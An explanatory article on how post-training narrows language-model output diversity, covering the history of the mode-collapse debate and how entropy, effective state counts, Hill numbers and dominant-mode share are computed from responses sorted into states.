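# Measuring how much output diversity language models lose after training on human feedback, with entropy, effective state count and dominant-mode share

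## What does it mean for a tuned model's outputs to narrow?

Output diversity is the variety among the texts a language model produces, either in repeated answers to one request or in answers to many different requests. Companies that build chat assistants start from a model that has learned only to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training usually makes the model more useful, but it often makes its answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list earlier findings of this kind in summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing. In severe cases, which researchers call mode collapse, most outputs fall into one or a few kinds of response.

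To measure the narrowing, a researcher samples many responses from the model and sorts them into kinds. The researcher then summarises how the responses are spread across those kinds with a number such as the Shannon entropy, the effective number of kinds or the share of responses in the most common kind.

### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

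p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and each press of a "regenerate" button draws a new response from it. There are far too many possible responses to list, so researchers learn about the distribution mostly by sampling.

Two sampling settings change a model's outputs without changing the model. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and T = 2 gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up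 to at least p and drops the rest. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the first two tokens remain, with probabilities rescaled to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the third cannot be drawn.

A diversity figure depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured diversity at temperature 1 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 throughout, even for a base model with a recommended temperature of 1.0, so that model's outputs are somewhat narrower than they would be at its default settings.

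### The training stages

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its output can drift away from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then moves on to an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers the same prompt in two tidy sentences. Some of the variety that tuning removes is this kind of drift, which few users would miss.

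Post-training is the usual name for everything that developers do after the base model, and it comes in several forms.

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with desired responses. People may have written the responses, or another model may have.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Kirk and colleagues give the standard form of the quantity to maximise: the reward model's score, minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training and the SFT model it started from. That divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They set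 β to 0.05.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs with one preferred and one rejected response, but trains the language model on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. No human preference enters that check.

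These methods train the model on different signals, so a finding about one may not apply to another. An SFT model imitates its demonstrations, so its output diversity depends heavily on how varied they were. A reward model scores one response at a time, and a checking program checks only correctness. Details also differ within a method. Kirk and colleagues penalized their RLHF models for drifting from the SFT model, whereas the final reinforcement learning stage that Karouzos and colleagues studied had no such penalty.

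Each training stage also starts with whatever diversity the previous one left. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. Two of its branches, Think and Instruct, both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, while DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think. On this evidence, the claim that DPO narrows outputs is incomplete without the training data and the starting model. The two branches are also not independent, since Instruct starts from Think's SFT model rather than from the base model.

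A base model's outputs may already have narrowed before tuning begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction data and worked reasoning were added to the later part of base training to prepare the model for the stages that followed. A comparison that starts from such a base misses any narrowing this material caused.

### Twenty answers, before and after

In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a base model and its tuned version to "suggest one thing to do on a free Saturday", collects 20 answers from each, and sorts the answers by main activity.

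| Main activity suggested | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Go for a walk or hike | 4 | 13 |
| Visit a museum or gallery | 3 | 4 |
| Cook or bake | 3 | 2 |
| Read or watch a film at home | 3 | 0 |
| See friends or family | 2 | 1 |
| Repair or tidy something | 2 | 0 |
| Play a sport | 1 | 0 |
| No suggestion: the text runs on into something else | 2 | 0 |

Each row is a state, meaning a category of responses that the researcher counts as the same behaviour under a stated rule. The rule here is "same main activity", so "Pack a sandwich and follow the coast path" and "find a trail within an hour of home" belong to the same state even though they share almost no words. The tuned model's outputs are narrower because they occupy four states instead of the base model's eight, and the most common state has grown from 20% of the answers to 65%.

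The figures depend on the rule for sorting answers into states. If the researcher split walks into coastal, woodland and city walks, the tuned model's 13 answers might spread over three states, and the same texts would look more varied. An emptied row is also not always a loss, since nobody wanted the two answers that made no suggestion. A zero in the table means only that the state did not appear in 20 draws, so the tuned model may still suggest a sport occasionally.

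The table shows per-prompt diversity, the variety among repeated responses to one prompt. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among responses to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues define both for any diversity score D that takes a set of texts and returns a number. They drew K = 16 responses to each of N = 500 prompts. If Oᵢ is the set of 16 responses to prompt i, then

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) × [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N)]

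and across-prompt diversity is D applied once, to a set made up of the first response to each of the 500 prompts. (Their own terms are "per-input" and "cross-input".)

A model's diversity per prompt can differ from its diversity across prompts. A model that gave a different answer to each question, but always the same answer when a question was repeated, would have no diversity per prompt and plenty across prompts. That would be ideal for a reference book. A model that steered every conversation towards hiking would have little of either kind, and a user could notice this without asking any question twice.

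### How the question arose

Much of the early discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 blog post by janus, the pen name of a researcher then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compares text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies to the question "Are bugs real?", all to the effect that it has no one answer. Individual tokens often had a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave widely varying replies. janus then asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 concentrated heavily on 97. Rewording the request often changed the most likely number, whose probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

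Tuning seems to do more than lower the effective temperature, because raising the temperature didn't restore the lost variety when janus tried it on the question about bugs. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text kept close to the same template until it soon broke down into nonsense. A higher temperature flattens the whole distribution, so senseless tokens gain probability along with sensible alternatives, and here the text became nonsense before the model dropped its dominant phrasing.

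The post also has an anecdote about narrowing across prompts. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told janus that a team at OpenAI had trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and that its stories then ended up at a wedding party however they began. By contrast, text-davinci-002 tended to give different stock answers to dissimilar prompts.

These observations come from prompts that janus picked by hand, and some other prompts did yield varied output. For example, when janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were fairly evenly distributed. The post showed that there was narrowing worth measuring, but did not measure how common it was.

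It was also wrong about the cause, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Eleven days later, janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had used what it described as a "similar but slightly different" method on the same human feedback data. janus had attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people over months, and nobody had objected.

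Commenters under the correction cited OpenAI's documentation, which described the method as a form of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. But Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning may have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

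Davinci may also have been the wrong baseline. In a footnote to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus thought text-davinci-002 was more likely to have descended from code-davinci-002 than from davinci. Davinci and code-davinci-002 had very similar random-number preferences, so the choice of baseline may have mattered little on that test. Still, comparing a tuned model with one it may not descend from is weak evidence of what training changed.

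In March 2023 a follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the original results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI did train with RLHF. In some cases the RLHF models gave higher-entropy outputs than base models. The follow-up is labeled "confident but not certain" and covers a handful of OpenAI models whose training data is not public, so it does not rule out that RLHF causes mode collapse in other models.

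To tell which stage narrows a model's outputs, a researcher has to compare the model before and after that stage and know what the stage consisted of. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant gives only the total change. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT models with RLHF models trained from them, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a pipeline that its researchers controlled. Open releases have since made such work easier. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled four published stages of one model, OLMo 2 7B: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. It predicted in advance that diversity would fall from base to SFT and again from SFT to DPO, and that the RLVR model would end up below the base. It made no prediction about the change from DPO to RLVR.

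### Who needs the measurement

Narrower outputs matter mostly to people who use many responses together, and matter little to someone who asks a factual question once and reads one answer.

Some users sample many attempts at a problem and keep one that passes a check, or take the most frequent answer. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem in a set, while a second always solves the same half and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem, so the benchmark doesn't reveal the difference between them. With 16 independent attempts per problem and a reliable checker, the first model solves practically every problem, while the second still solves only half.

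Narrow outputs can also mislead social scientists who use a model to simulate a population. If 60% of real respondents would answer yes to a question and the model answers yes every time, the simulated survey gets the majority answer right but wrongly shows everyone agreeing. Kirk and colleagues also list scientific research and red teaming among the uses that need varied outputs. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and a tool that keeps proposing the same attack finds few of them.

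*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website that is openly hostile to the effect, argues that it persists in writing because it is hard to see. Tuning often improves the default answer a great deal, and any single story or poem may look good. The sameness shows up only across many outputs, which a casual user never collects.

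## What do entropy, effective state count and dominant-mode share each tell us?

After researchers sort a model's responses into states, entropy, effective state count and dominant-mode share each summarize the distribution as a single number. In the definitions, pᵢ is the probability that a response falls into state i, and K is the number of states. The definitions are easier to follow with exact probabilities, but real studies have only the shares in a sample, which give biased results when the sample is small.

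Suppose a base model's responses to one prompt fall into eight states with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. After tuning, the responses fall into six states with probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The tuned model's responses are less diverse, but the size of the loss depends on the measure.

### Entropy

Claude Shannon introduced his entropy in 1948, for work on communication. Its formula is

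H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a state with zero probability adds nothing. Since −ln p equals ln(1/p), H is the average of ln(1/pᵢ) over the model's responses. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, describes ln(1/p) as the surprise at seeing an event of probability p. Surprise is close to 0 for a near-certain event and grows as the event gets rarer, so H is the average surprise per response. It is 0 when every response falls into the same state. For K states it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all of them are equally likely.

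In the base model, the most common state adds 0.30 × ln(1/0.30) = 0.361 to the entropy. The states with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15 add 0.322 and 0.285, each state at 0.10 adds 0.230, and each state at 0.05 adds 0.150. The total is H = 1.88, close to the maximum of ln 8 = 2.08. For the tuned model, the terms 0.095, 0.150, 0.078 and three of 0.046 add up to H = 0.46.

The entropy of a very narrow model depends heavily on its rare responses. The state that contains 90% of the tuned model's responses contributes only about a fifth of its entropy, and the five states that share the other 10% contribute the rest. A researcher whose sample missed the three rarest states, but had the others in the right proportions, would calculate an entropy of 0.30 instead of 0.46.

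Entropy is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) bits, so the base model's entropy of 1.88 nats is 2.71 bits.

Bits have a concrete meaning in data compression. Leinster takes four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and encodes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so a string of them can be read in only one way. The average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 binary digits per symbol. This equals the entropy in bits, and no code of this kind can have a shorter average length. Entropy also limits how quickly yes-or-no questions can identify the state a response fell into. If the entropy is H bits, the best strategy takes an average of at least H but fewer than H + 1 questions.

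### The effective state count

The effective state count is exp(H), the number e raised to the power H. If K states are equally likely, each has probability 1/K, and

H = −K × (1/K) × ln(1/K) = ln K

so exp(H) = K. For an uneven distribution, exp(H) is the number of equally likely states that would have the same entropy. It comes to 6.5 for the base model and 1.6 for the tuned one. The base model has eight states but is only about as varied as a model that picks evenly among six or seven. The tuned model has six, yet it is less varied than a fair coin.

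Leinster also gives a way to understand the count without going through entropy. If 1/pᵢ is the rarity of state i, then

exp(H) = (1/p₁)^p₁ × (1/p₂)^p₂ × … × (1/p_K)^p_K

which is the geometric mean of the rarities, weighted by how often each state occurs. A model has a high count when its typical response belongs to a rare state.

The choice of logarithm doesn't affect the count as long as both steps use the same base, because e to the power of H in nats equals 2 to the power of H in bits. It is easy to mix the two. A researcher who computed the base model's entropy as 2.71 bits and then took e^2.71 would report 15 effective states, which is impossible because the count can never exceed K, the number of states, and the base model has only eight.

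The count also responds sensibly to finer sorting. Suppose a researcher finds that every state really contains two equally common kinds of response, and splits each one. A state with probability pᵢ becomes two states with probability pᵢ/2. Summing over the original states,

new H = −Σ 2 × (pᵢ/2) × ln(pᵢ/2) = −Σ pᵢ × (ln pᵢ − ln 2) = H + ln 2

because the pᵢ add up to 1. Taking exponentials gives 2 × exp(H), so the count doubles. This is a case of the replication principle, which van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, states for pooled collections: if two collections have the same distribution of shares but no types in common, pooling them should double the diversity.

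The split doubles the effective state count in both models, from 6.5 to 13.1 in the base model and from 1.6 to 3.2 in the tuned one. It also raises entropy by ln 2, or 0.69, in both, which is a 37% rise for the base model and a 150% rise for the tuned one.

Percentage changes in entropy are a poor guide to how much diversity a model has lost. Leinster illustrates this with two examples adapted from Lou Jost, who has argued that diversity measures should always be effective numbers. In the first, a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species, and entropy falls by only 17%. In the second, a community of four equally common species loses one of them, and entropy falls by 21%. The effective count falls by 90% in the first example and by 25% in the second.

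In the other example, a court case, an oil company wants to work on half of a group of 16 equal islands, which would destroy all the wildlife on those eight. Each island has an effective count of 4 species and no species lives on two islands, so the group's count is 64 before the work and 32 after it. The company's lawyers can argue that 83% of the "diversity" will survive, because ln 32 is 83% of ln 64. The environmentalists' lawyers can reply that 83% will disappear, because the doomed islands hold ln 32 out of ln 64. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the work would actually destroy half of the diversity.

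In the example of the base and tuned models, entropy falls by 75% and the effective state count by 76%. These percentages are close only because of the particular shares in this example.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims in the outputs of 27 language-model systems. They chose exp(H) partly because a system that scores twice as high is effectively twice as diverse. They rejected the plain number of different claims because it ignores how often each claim occurs.

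Entropy is still more convenient for algebra, because it adds where counts multiply. If broad response states are divided into narrower ones, the chain rule says that the total entropy is the entropy of the broad states plus the average entropy within them. In Leinster's example, a community has two equally common genera, one with 45 equally common species and the other with 5. Its entropy is ln 2 + ½ ln 45 + ½ ln 5, which equals ln 30. The community has 50 species but an effective count of 30, because half of its members belong to the genus with only 5 species.

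The chain rule also gives the gap between a pooled count and per-prompt diversity. If a researcher pools equal numbers of responses to 500 prompts that share no states, the pooled count is 500 times the geometric mean of the per-prompt counts.

### The dominant-mode share

The dominant-mode share, p_max, is the probability of the most common state, which is 0.30 for the base model and 0.90 for the tuned one. Someone who always guessed that state would be right at this rate. The share also roughly indicates what a user would notice, since a user of the tuned model needs ten draws on average to get a response from any other state, compared with 1.4 for the base model.

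The share sets a floor under the effective state count. No state is more likely than the dominant one, so ln(1/pᵢ) is at least ln(1/p_max) for every state. H is an average of those terms and can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Therefore

exp(H) ≥ 1/p_max

with equality only when all the states that occur are equally likely. In the example, 6.5 is above 1/0.30 = 3.3, and 1.6 is above 1/0.90 = 1.1. The inequality is a handy check on published figures. An effective count of 1.5 and a dominant-mode share of 0.50 cannot both be right for the same distribution, because the count would have to be at least 2.

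p_max sets no matching ceiling on the effective count, because it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided. One model might split its responses evenly between two states, while another puts 0.50 on one state and 0.01 on each of fifty others. Both have a dominant-mode share of 0.50, but their effective counts are 2 and 14.1. If the second model divided its remaining 0.50 equally among m states, its count would be 2√m, which grows without limit as m increases.

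When the dominant-mode share is very high, the effective state count can vary much less. If the dominant state has a share of 0.90 and m equally likely states divide the rest, the count is about 1.38 × m^0.1, which is only 2.8 even with a thousand minor states. The dominant-mode share is therefore a fair summary of a model that has nearly collapsed, but a poor one if the model has narrowed moderately.

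The effective count also has a limitation, because two models with very different output distributions can have nearly the same count. A model with four equally likely states has a count of 4. A model with one state at 0.70 and thirteen others sharing the remaining 0.30 equally has a count of 3.98, even though its users would get the same kind of answer seven times out of ten. The dominant-mode share shows the difference, at 0.25 for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

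### One family of counts

The number of states, exp(H) and 1/p_max are all members of one family. The ecologist Mark Hill introduced it in 1973, and its members now carry his name. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_K^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum covers only states with non-zero probability. The order q, which can be any number from 0 upwards, sets how little weight rare states receive.

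At q = 0 every term in the bracket equals 1, so D₀ is the number of states. A state with a probability of one in a million adds as much to D₀ as the dominant state.

The formula is undefined at q = 1 because the exponent becomes 1/0, but D_q approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D_q is ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q). At q = 1 the numerator is ln 1 = 0 and the denominator is also 0, so the limit is the ratio of their slopes. The numerator's slope at q = 1 is Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is −H, and the denominator's slope is −1, so ln D_q approaches H.

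At q = 2 the formula gives D₂ = 1/Σ pᵢ², which ecologists call the inverse Simpson concentration. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two independent responses fall into the same state, which is 0.18 for the base model and 0.81 for the tuned one. Leinster points out that D₂ is therefore the average number of pairs that must be drawn to find a matching pair.

As q goes to infinity, the largest probability dominates the sum, and D_q approaches 1/p_max. Ecologists call this the Berger–Parker index.

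Information theory already had the same family in logarithmic form. The Rényi entropy of order q, which Alfréd Rényi defined in 1961, equals ln D_q. Shannon entropy is the case q = 1, and −ln p_max is the case q = ∞.

| Distribution | Order 0: number of states | Order 1: exp(H) | Order 2: inverse Simpson | Infinite order: 1/p_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Tuned model | 6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
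| Two states at 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One state at 0.50, fifty at 0.01 | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Four states at 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One state at 0.70, thirteen sharing 0.30 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Leinster proves that D_q falls as q increases, or stays constant if the states are equally likely, so the numbers in a row never rise from left to right. For example, exp(H) is never less than 1/p_max. A steep drop across a row indicates a few common states and a long tail of rare ones.

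The measured loss of diversity from tuning depends on the order. In the example, tuning removes 25% of the diversity at order 0, 76% at order 1, 78% at order 2 and 67% at infinite order. All four figures are correct, so someone who wanted to play down the loss could report only the 25%.

Leinster recommends reporting the whole curve of D_q against q, which he calls a diversity profile, partly because of this risk of cherry-picking. Which of two distributions is more diverse can depend on the order. In the table, the distribution with a state at 0.70 has far more states than the one with four equal states, but a much lower effective count at order 2. Such reversals are common in field data. Leinster cites counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

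*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) recounts how ecologists defined dozens of competing diversity measures, until one critic declared species diversity a "nonconcept". Ecologists then increasingly agreed on Hill numbers, partly because many of the older measures turned out to be special cases of one formula.

Order 0 is the least useful member of the family for language models. At temperature 1 without top-p truncation, a model gives some probability to almost any text, so the true number of states counts nearly every state the sorting rule allows. A study can report only the number of states it saw, which depends heavily on how many responses it drew. Orders 1 and 2 and the dominant-mode share put less weight on very rare states, and together they separate all the distributions in the table.

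### Other names for the same quantities

The same measures turn up under many names, and some of those names also have other meanings.

Wright and colleagues call exp(H) "Hill–Shannon diversity", and other writers call it "true diversity" or the "numbers equivalent" of entropy. Gallagher, Reagan and colleagues (2017), in *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests*, computed it from the words of tweets as 2^H, with H in bits, and called it "effective diversity". They note that it is also the perplexity of the text. In work on language models, though, perplexity usually means how poorly a model predicts a given text, averaged per token. A model's perplexity on a test set is therefore not a measure of how its outputs spread over states.

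Yu, Li and Wu (2026) use the term "effective number of modes" in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a study of RLVR. Their modes are solution strategies, and their formula is exp(H). They define "retention" as the count after training divided by the count before it. For the tuned model in the example, retention would be 1.6/6.5, or 24%.

Every Hill number is an effective count, so the word "effective" alone doesn't identify the order. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that, in statistics, the whole family also measures how many equally weighted samples a set of unequally weighted ones is equivalent to.

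Researchers use Simpson's name for Σ pᵢ², 1/Σ pᵢ² and 1 − Σ pᵢ², so a reader has to check which one a paper used. 1 − Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two responses differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, apply it to correct answers only and call it "pairwise correct-mode diversity". The measure runs from 0 towards 1, and near 1 it changes little even when diversity changes a lot. Going from 10 equally likely states to 20 doubles the effective count but raises 1 − Σ pᵢ² only from 0.90 to 0.95.

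The dominant-mode share, p_max, is also called the "modal probability", and some writers use "Berger–Parker index" for p_max rather than 1/p_max. The reported value shows which is meant, since p_max is at most 1 and 1/p_max is at least 1. The logarithmic form, −ln p_max, is called the "min-entropy".

### What the count leaves out

The formulas use only the states' shares, not their labels, so the count cannot show which states remain after training. If one tuned model suggests a hike 90% of the time and another suggests a museum 90% of the time, with the same minor shares, both have a count of 1.6. The six states of a tuned model may not all be among the eight of its base model, because training can introduce new kinds of response. To find out which states were lost, a researcher has to compare the base and tuned models' lists of states.

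The count can also fall because training removes responses that nobody wanted. Suppose half of a model's answers to a mathematics problem are correct and divide evenly among 4 methods, while the other half are wrong and divide evenly among 16 kinds of mistake. By the chain rule for entropy, the effective count is 2 × √(4 × 16) = 16. If training then eliminates the mistakes and leaves the 4 methods equally likely, the count falls to 4, even though the model still uses every correct method, each twice as often as before.

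Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only responses with a correct final answer and valid reasoning. In the mathematics example, this count would be 4 both before and after training. It measures something different from a count over all responses, so the two are not comparable. Restricting the count to correct responses also does not show how valuable each one is, and d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that having more correct solutions is not better in itself.

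These measures also miss variation within a state. By the chain rule, the entropy over complete texts equals the entropy over states plus the average entropy of the texts within a state. If a model starts using the same sentence for every hiking suggestion, its wording becomes less varied, but its effective state count stays the same. Yu and colleagues treat this as standardization and use "collapse" only for a loss of distinct strategies.

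Neither the effective state count nor the dominant-mode share shows how many states a model could produce. Yu and colleagues define collapse as a concentration of probability, because a model's output probabilities rarely reach exactly zero. The tuned model in the example still has three states with a probability of 0.01 each, and any one of those states has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 responses. An effective count of 1.6 describes what the model usually does under given sampling settings. Another prompt or a higher temperature may make the rare states more common.

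The count also does not reflect how different the states are from one another. Van Dam divides diversity into variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly the members are spread across them) and disparity (how much the types differ). He notes that exp(H) covers variety and balance, but that using it in effect means assuming all types are as different as they can be. In Leinster's example, a forest of ten equally common species has the same count whether the species are all larches or very different kinds of tree. Measures such as the Vendi score include similarity in the formula. With a plain count, a researcher can account for similarity only by merging similar states before counting.

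## How are free-text responses sorted into states that can be counted?

Entropy, effective state count and dominant-mode share depend on both the model and the rule used to sort its responses into states. The rule must consistently determine whether any two responses belong to the same state. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Otherwise a response could belong to two states, and the shares would not add up to 1.

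In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If each wording counts as a separate state, the entropy is 0.94, equivalent to 2.6 effective states. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33 and the effective state count to 1.4, and raises the dominant-mode share from 0.5 to 0.9.

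### Ten responses under two rules

Suppose a model gives these ten responses when asked to suggest a hobby for someone who has just retired. The fine rule groups responses that suggest the same specific activity, and the coarse rule groups responses that suggest the same broad type of activity.

| Response | Fine state | Coarse state |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening in general | Gardening |
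| Take up gardening | Gardening in general | Gardening |
| Grow vegetables | Vegetables | Gardening |
| Grow roses | Roses | Gardening |
| Watercolour painting | Watercolours | Arts and crafts |
| Paint in watercolours | Watercolours | Arts and crafts |
| Pottery | Pottery | Arts and crafts |
| Birdwatching | Birdwatching | Outdoor pursuits |
| Hiking | Hiking | Outdoor pursuits |
| Learn the piano | Piano | Music |

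The three measures come out very differently, and further apart still if exact wording is the rule:

| Rule | States seen | Entropy | Effective state count | Dominant-mode share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Fine | 8 | 2.03 | 7.6 | 0.20 |
| Coarse | 4 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 0.40 |

Merging states can never raise entropy. Take two states with probabilities a and b. Before the merger they contribute a ln(1/a) + b ln(1/b). Afterwards the single state contributes

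(a + b) ln(1/(a + b)) = a ln(1/(a + b)) + b ln(1/(a + b))

Since a + b is at least as large as a and as b, neither term on the right is larger than the matching term before the merger. The other states' contributions don't change, so the entropy can't rise, and it falls whenever a and b are both above zero. Any coarser rule is a series of such mergers, so it can't raise the entropy or the effective state count, which is the exponential of the entropy. It also can't lower the dominant-mode share.

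The proof covers a single set of responses, so it doesn't guarantee that two models keep the same diversity ranking when the sorting rule changes. Suppose model A divides its responses evenly among roses, vegetables, herbs and fruit trees, while model B divides its responses evenly between roses and the piano. If the rule counts each topic separately, A has 4 effective states and B has 2. If a coarser rule groups all the gardening topics together, A has 1 and B has 2.

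Neither rule is correct in general. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes diversity as a tree whose main branches are content and form. Content includes aspects such as sentiment and relevance, form includes aspects such as syntax and vocabulary, and each of these divides further. A researcher has to pick a level that suits how the outputs will be used, preferably before seeing which level gives the more striking result.

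### Exact match and programs

Exact match works when the answer is a number, a name or a multiple-choice letter, as in janus's request for a random integer. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Most of its mistakes come from counting equivalent answers as different states, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" or "0.5" and "1/2". Standardizing case and punctuation and removing stock phrases prevents many of these mistakes. Less often, exact match merges answers with different meanings, as when "Georgia" is a country in one response and an American state in another.

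When a computer can run or check a response, a program can identify which solution it gives. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks that specify the inputs but not what to compute from them. They ran each generated program on a fixed set of test inputs and treated two programs as equivalent if all their outputs matched, regardless of variable names or layout.

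Grouping programs by their test outputs wrongly merges two programs that differ only on an input missing from the tests. Shypula and colleagues tolerate this error because it can only make a model look less diverse. Grouping by output also merges different algorithms that produce the same result, which is a mistake if the researcher wants to count methods. It can wrongly split programs whose outputs differ only in rounding or format. Running the tests takes little compute, but someone has to build the tasks and the tests, and most prose can't be run and tested this way.

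### Mutual entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues use such a model to sort answers by meaning:

1. Make the first answer a state of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing state. The question goes in front of both answers, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
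3. Run the classifier in both directions. If it returns "entailment" both times, the answer joins that state.
4. If no state matches, the answer starts a new one.

The entropy over the resulting states is called semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues developed it to predict when a model's answers are unreliable, since answers that scatter over many meanings are more likely to be wrong. Their version weights each state by the model's probabilities for the texts in it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a "discrete" version that uses only the share of sampled answers in each state. The entropy in the hobby example was computed this way.

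Mutual entailment requires each answer to entail the other. It separates "She grows roses" from "she gardens" because the first entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first. This strictness also causes wrong splits. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from those that gave 1 October 1998, though the difference probably didn't matter to the question. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) shows it splitting two accurate descriptions of what happens to heated ice because they give the information in a different order.

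The classifier can merge two answers that are not quite equivalent. It may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so the states can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but found no noticeable problem in practice.

In the worst case, the method compares every pair of answers and runs the classifier twice per pair, so 10 answers require 90 runs and 100 answers require 9,900. It usually needs fewer runs, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each state. Each run also takes less compute than a run of the language model under study, because the classifier is much smaller.

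The method fails on long texts because two essays or stories will hardly ever entail each other. Every response becomes its own state, and the effective state count equals the sample size. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem for biographies by breaking them into single factual claims, and Wright and colleagues also counted claims instead of whole answers. Karouzos and colleagues left coding tasks out of their NLI-based measure because entailment has no clear meaning for program text.

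### Embeddings with a distance threshold

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and similar texts get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. A researcher sets a threshold and puts responses into the same state if their embeddings are closer than that.

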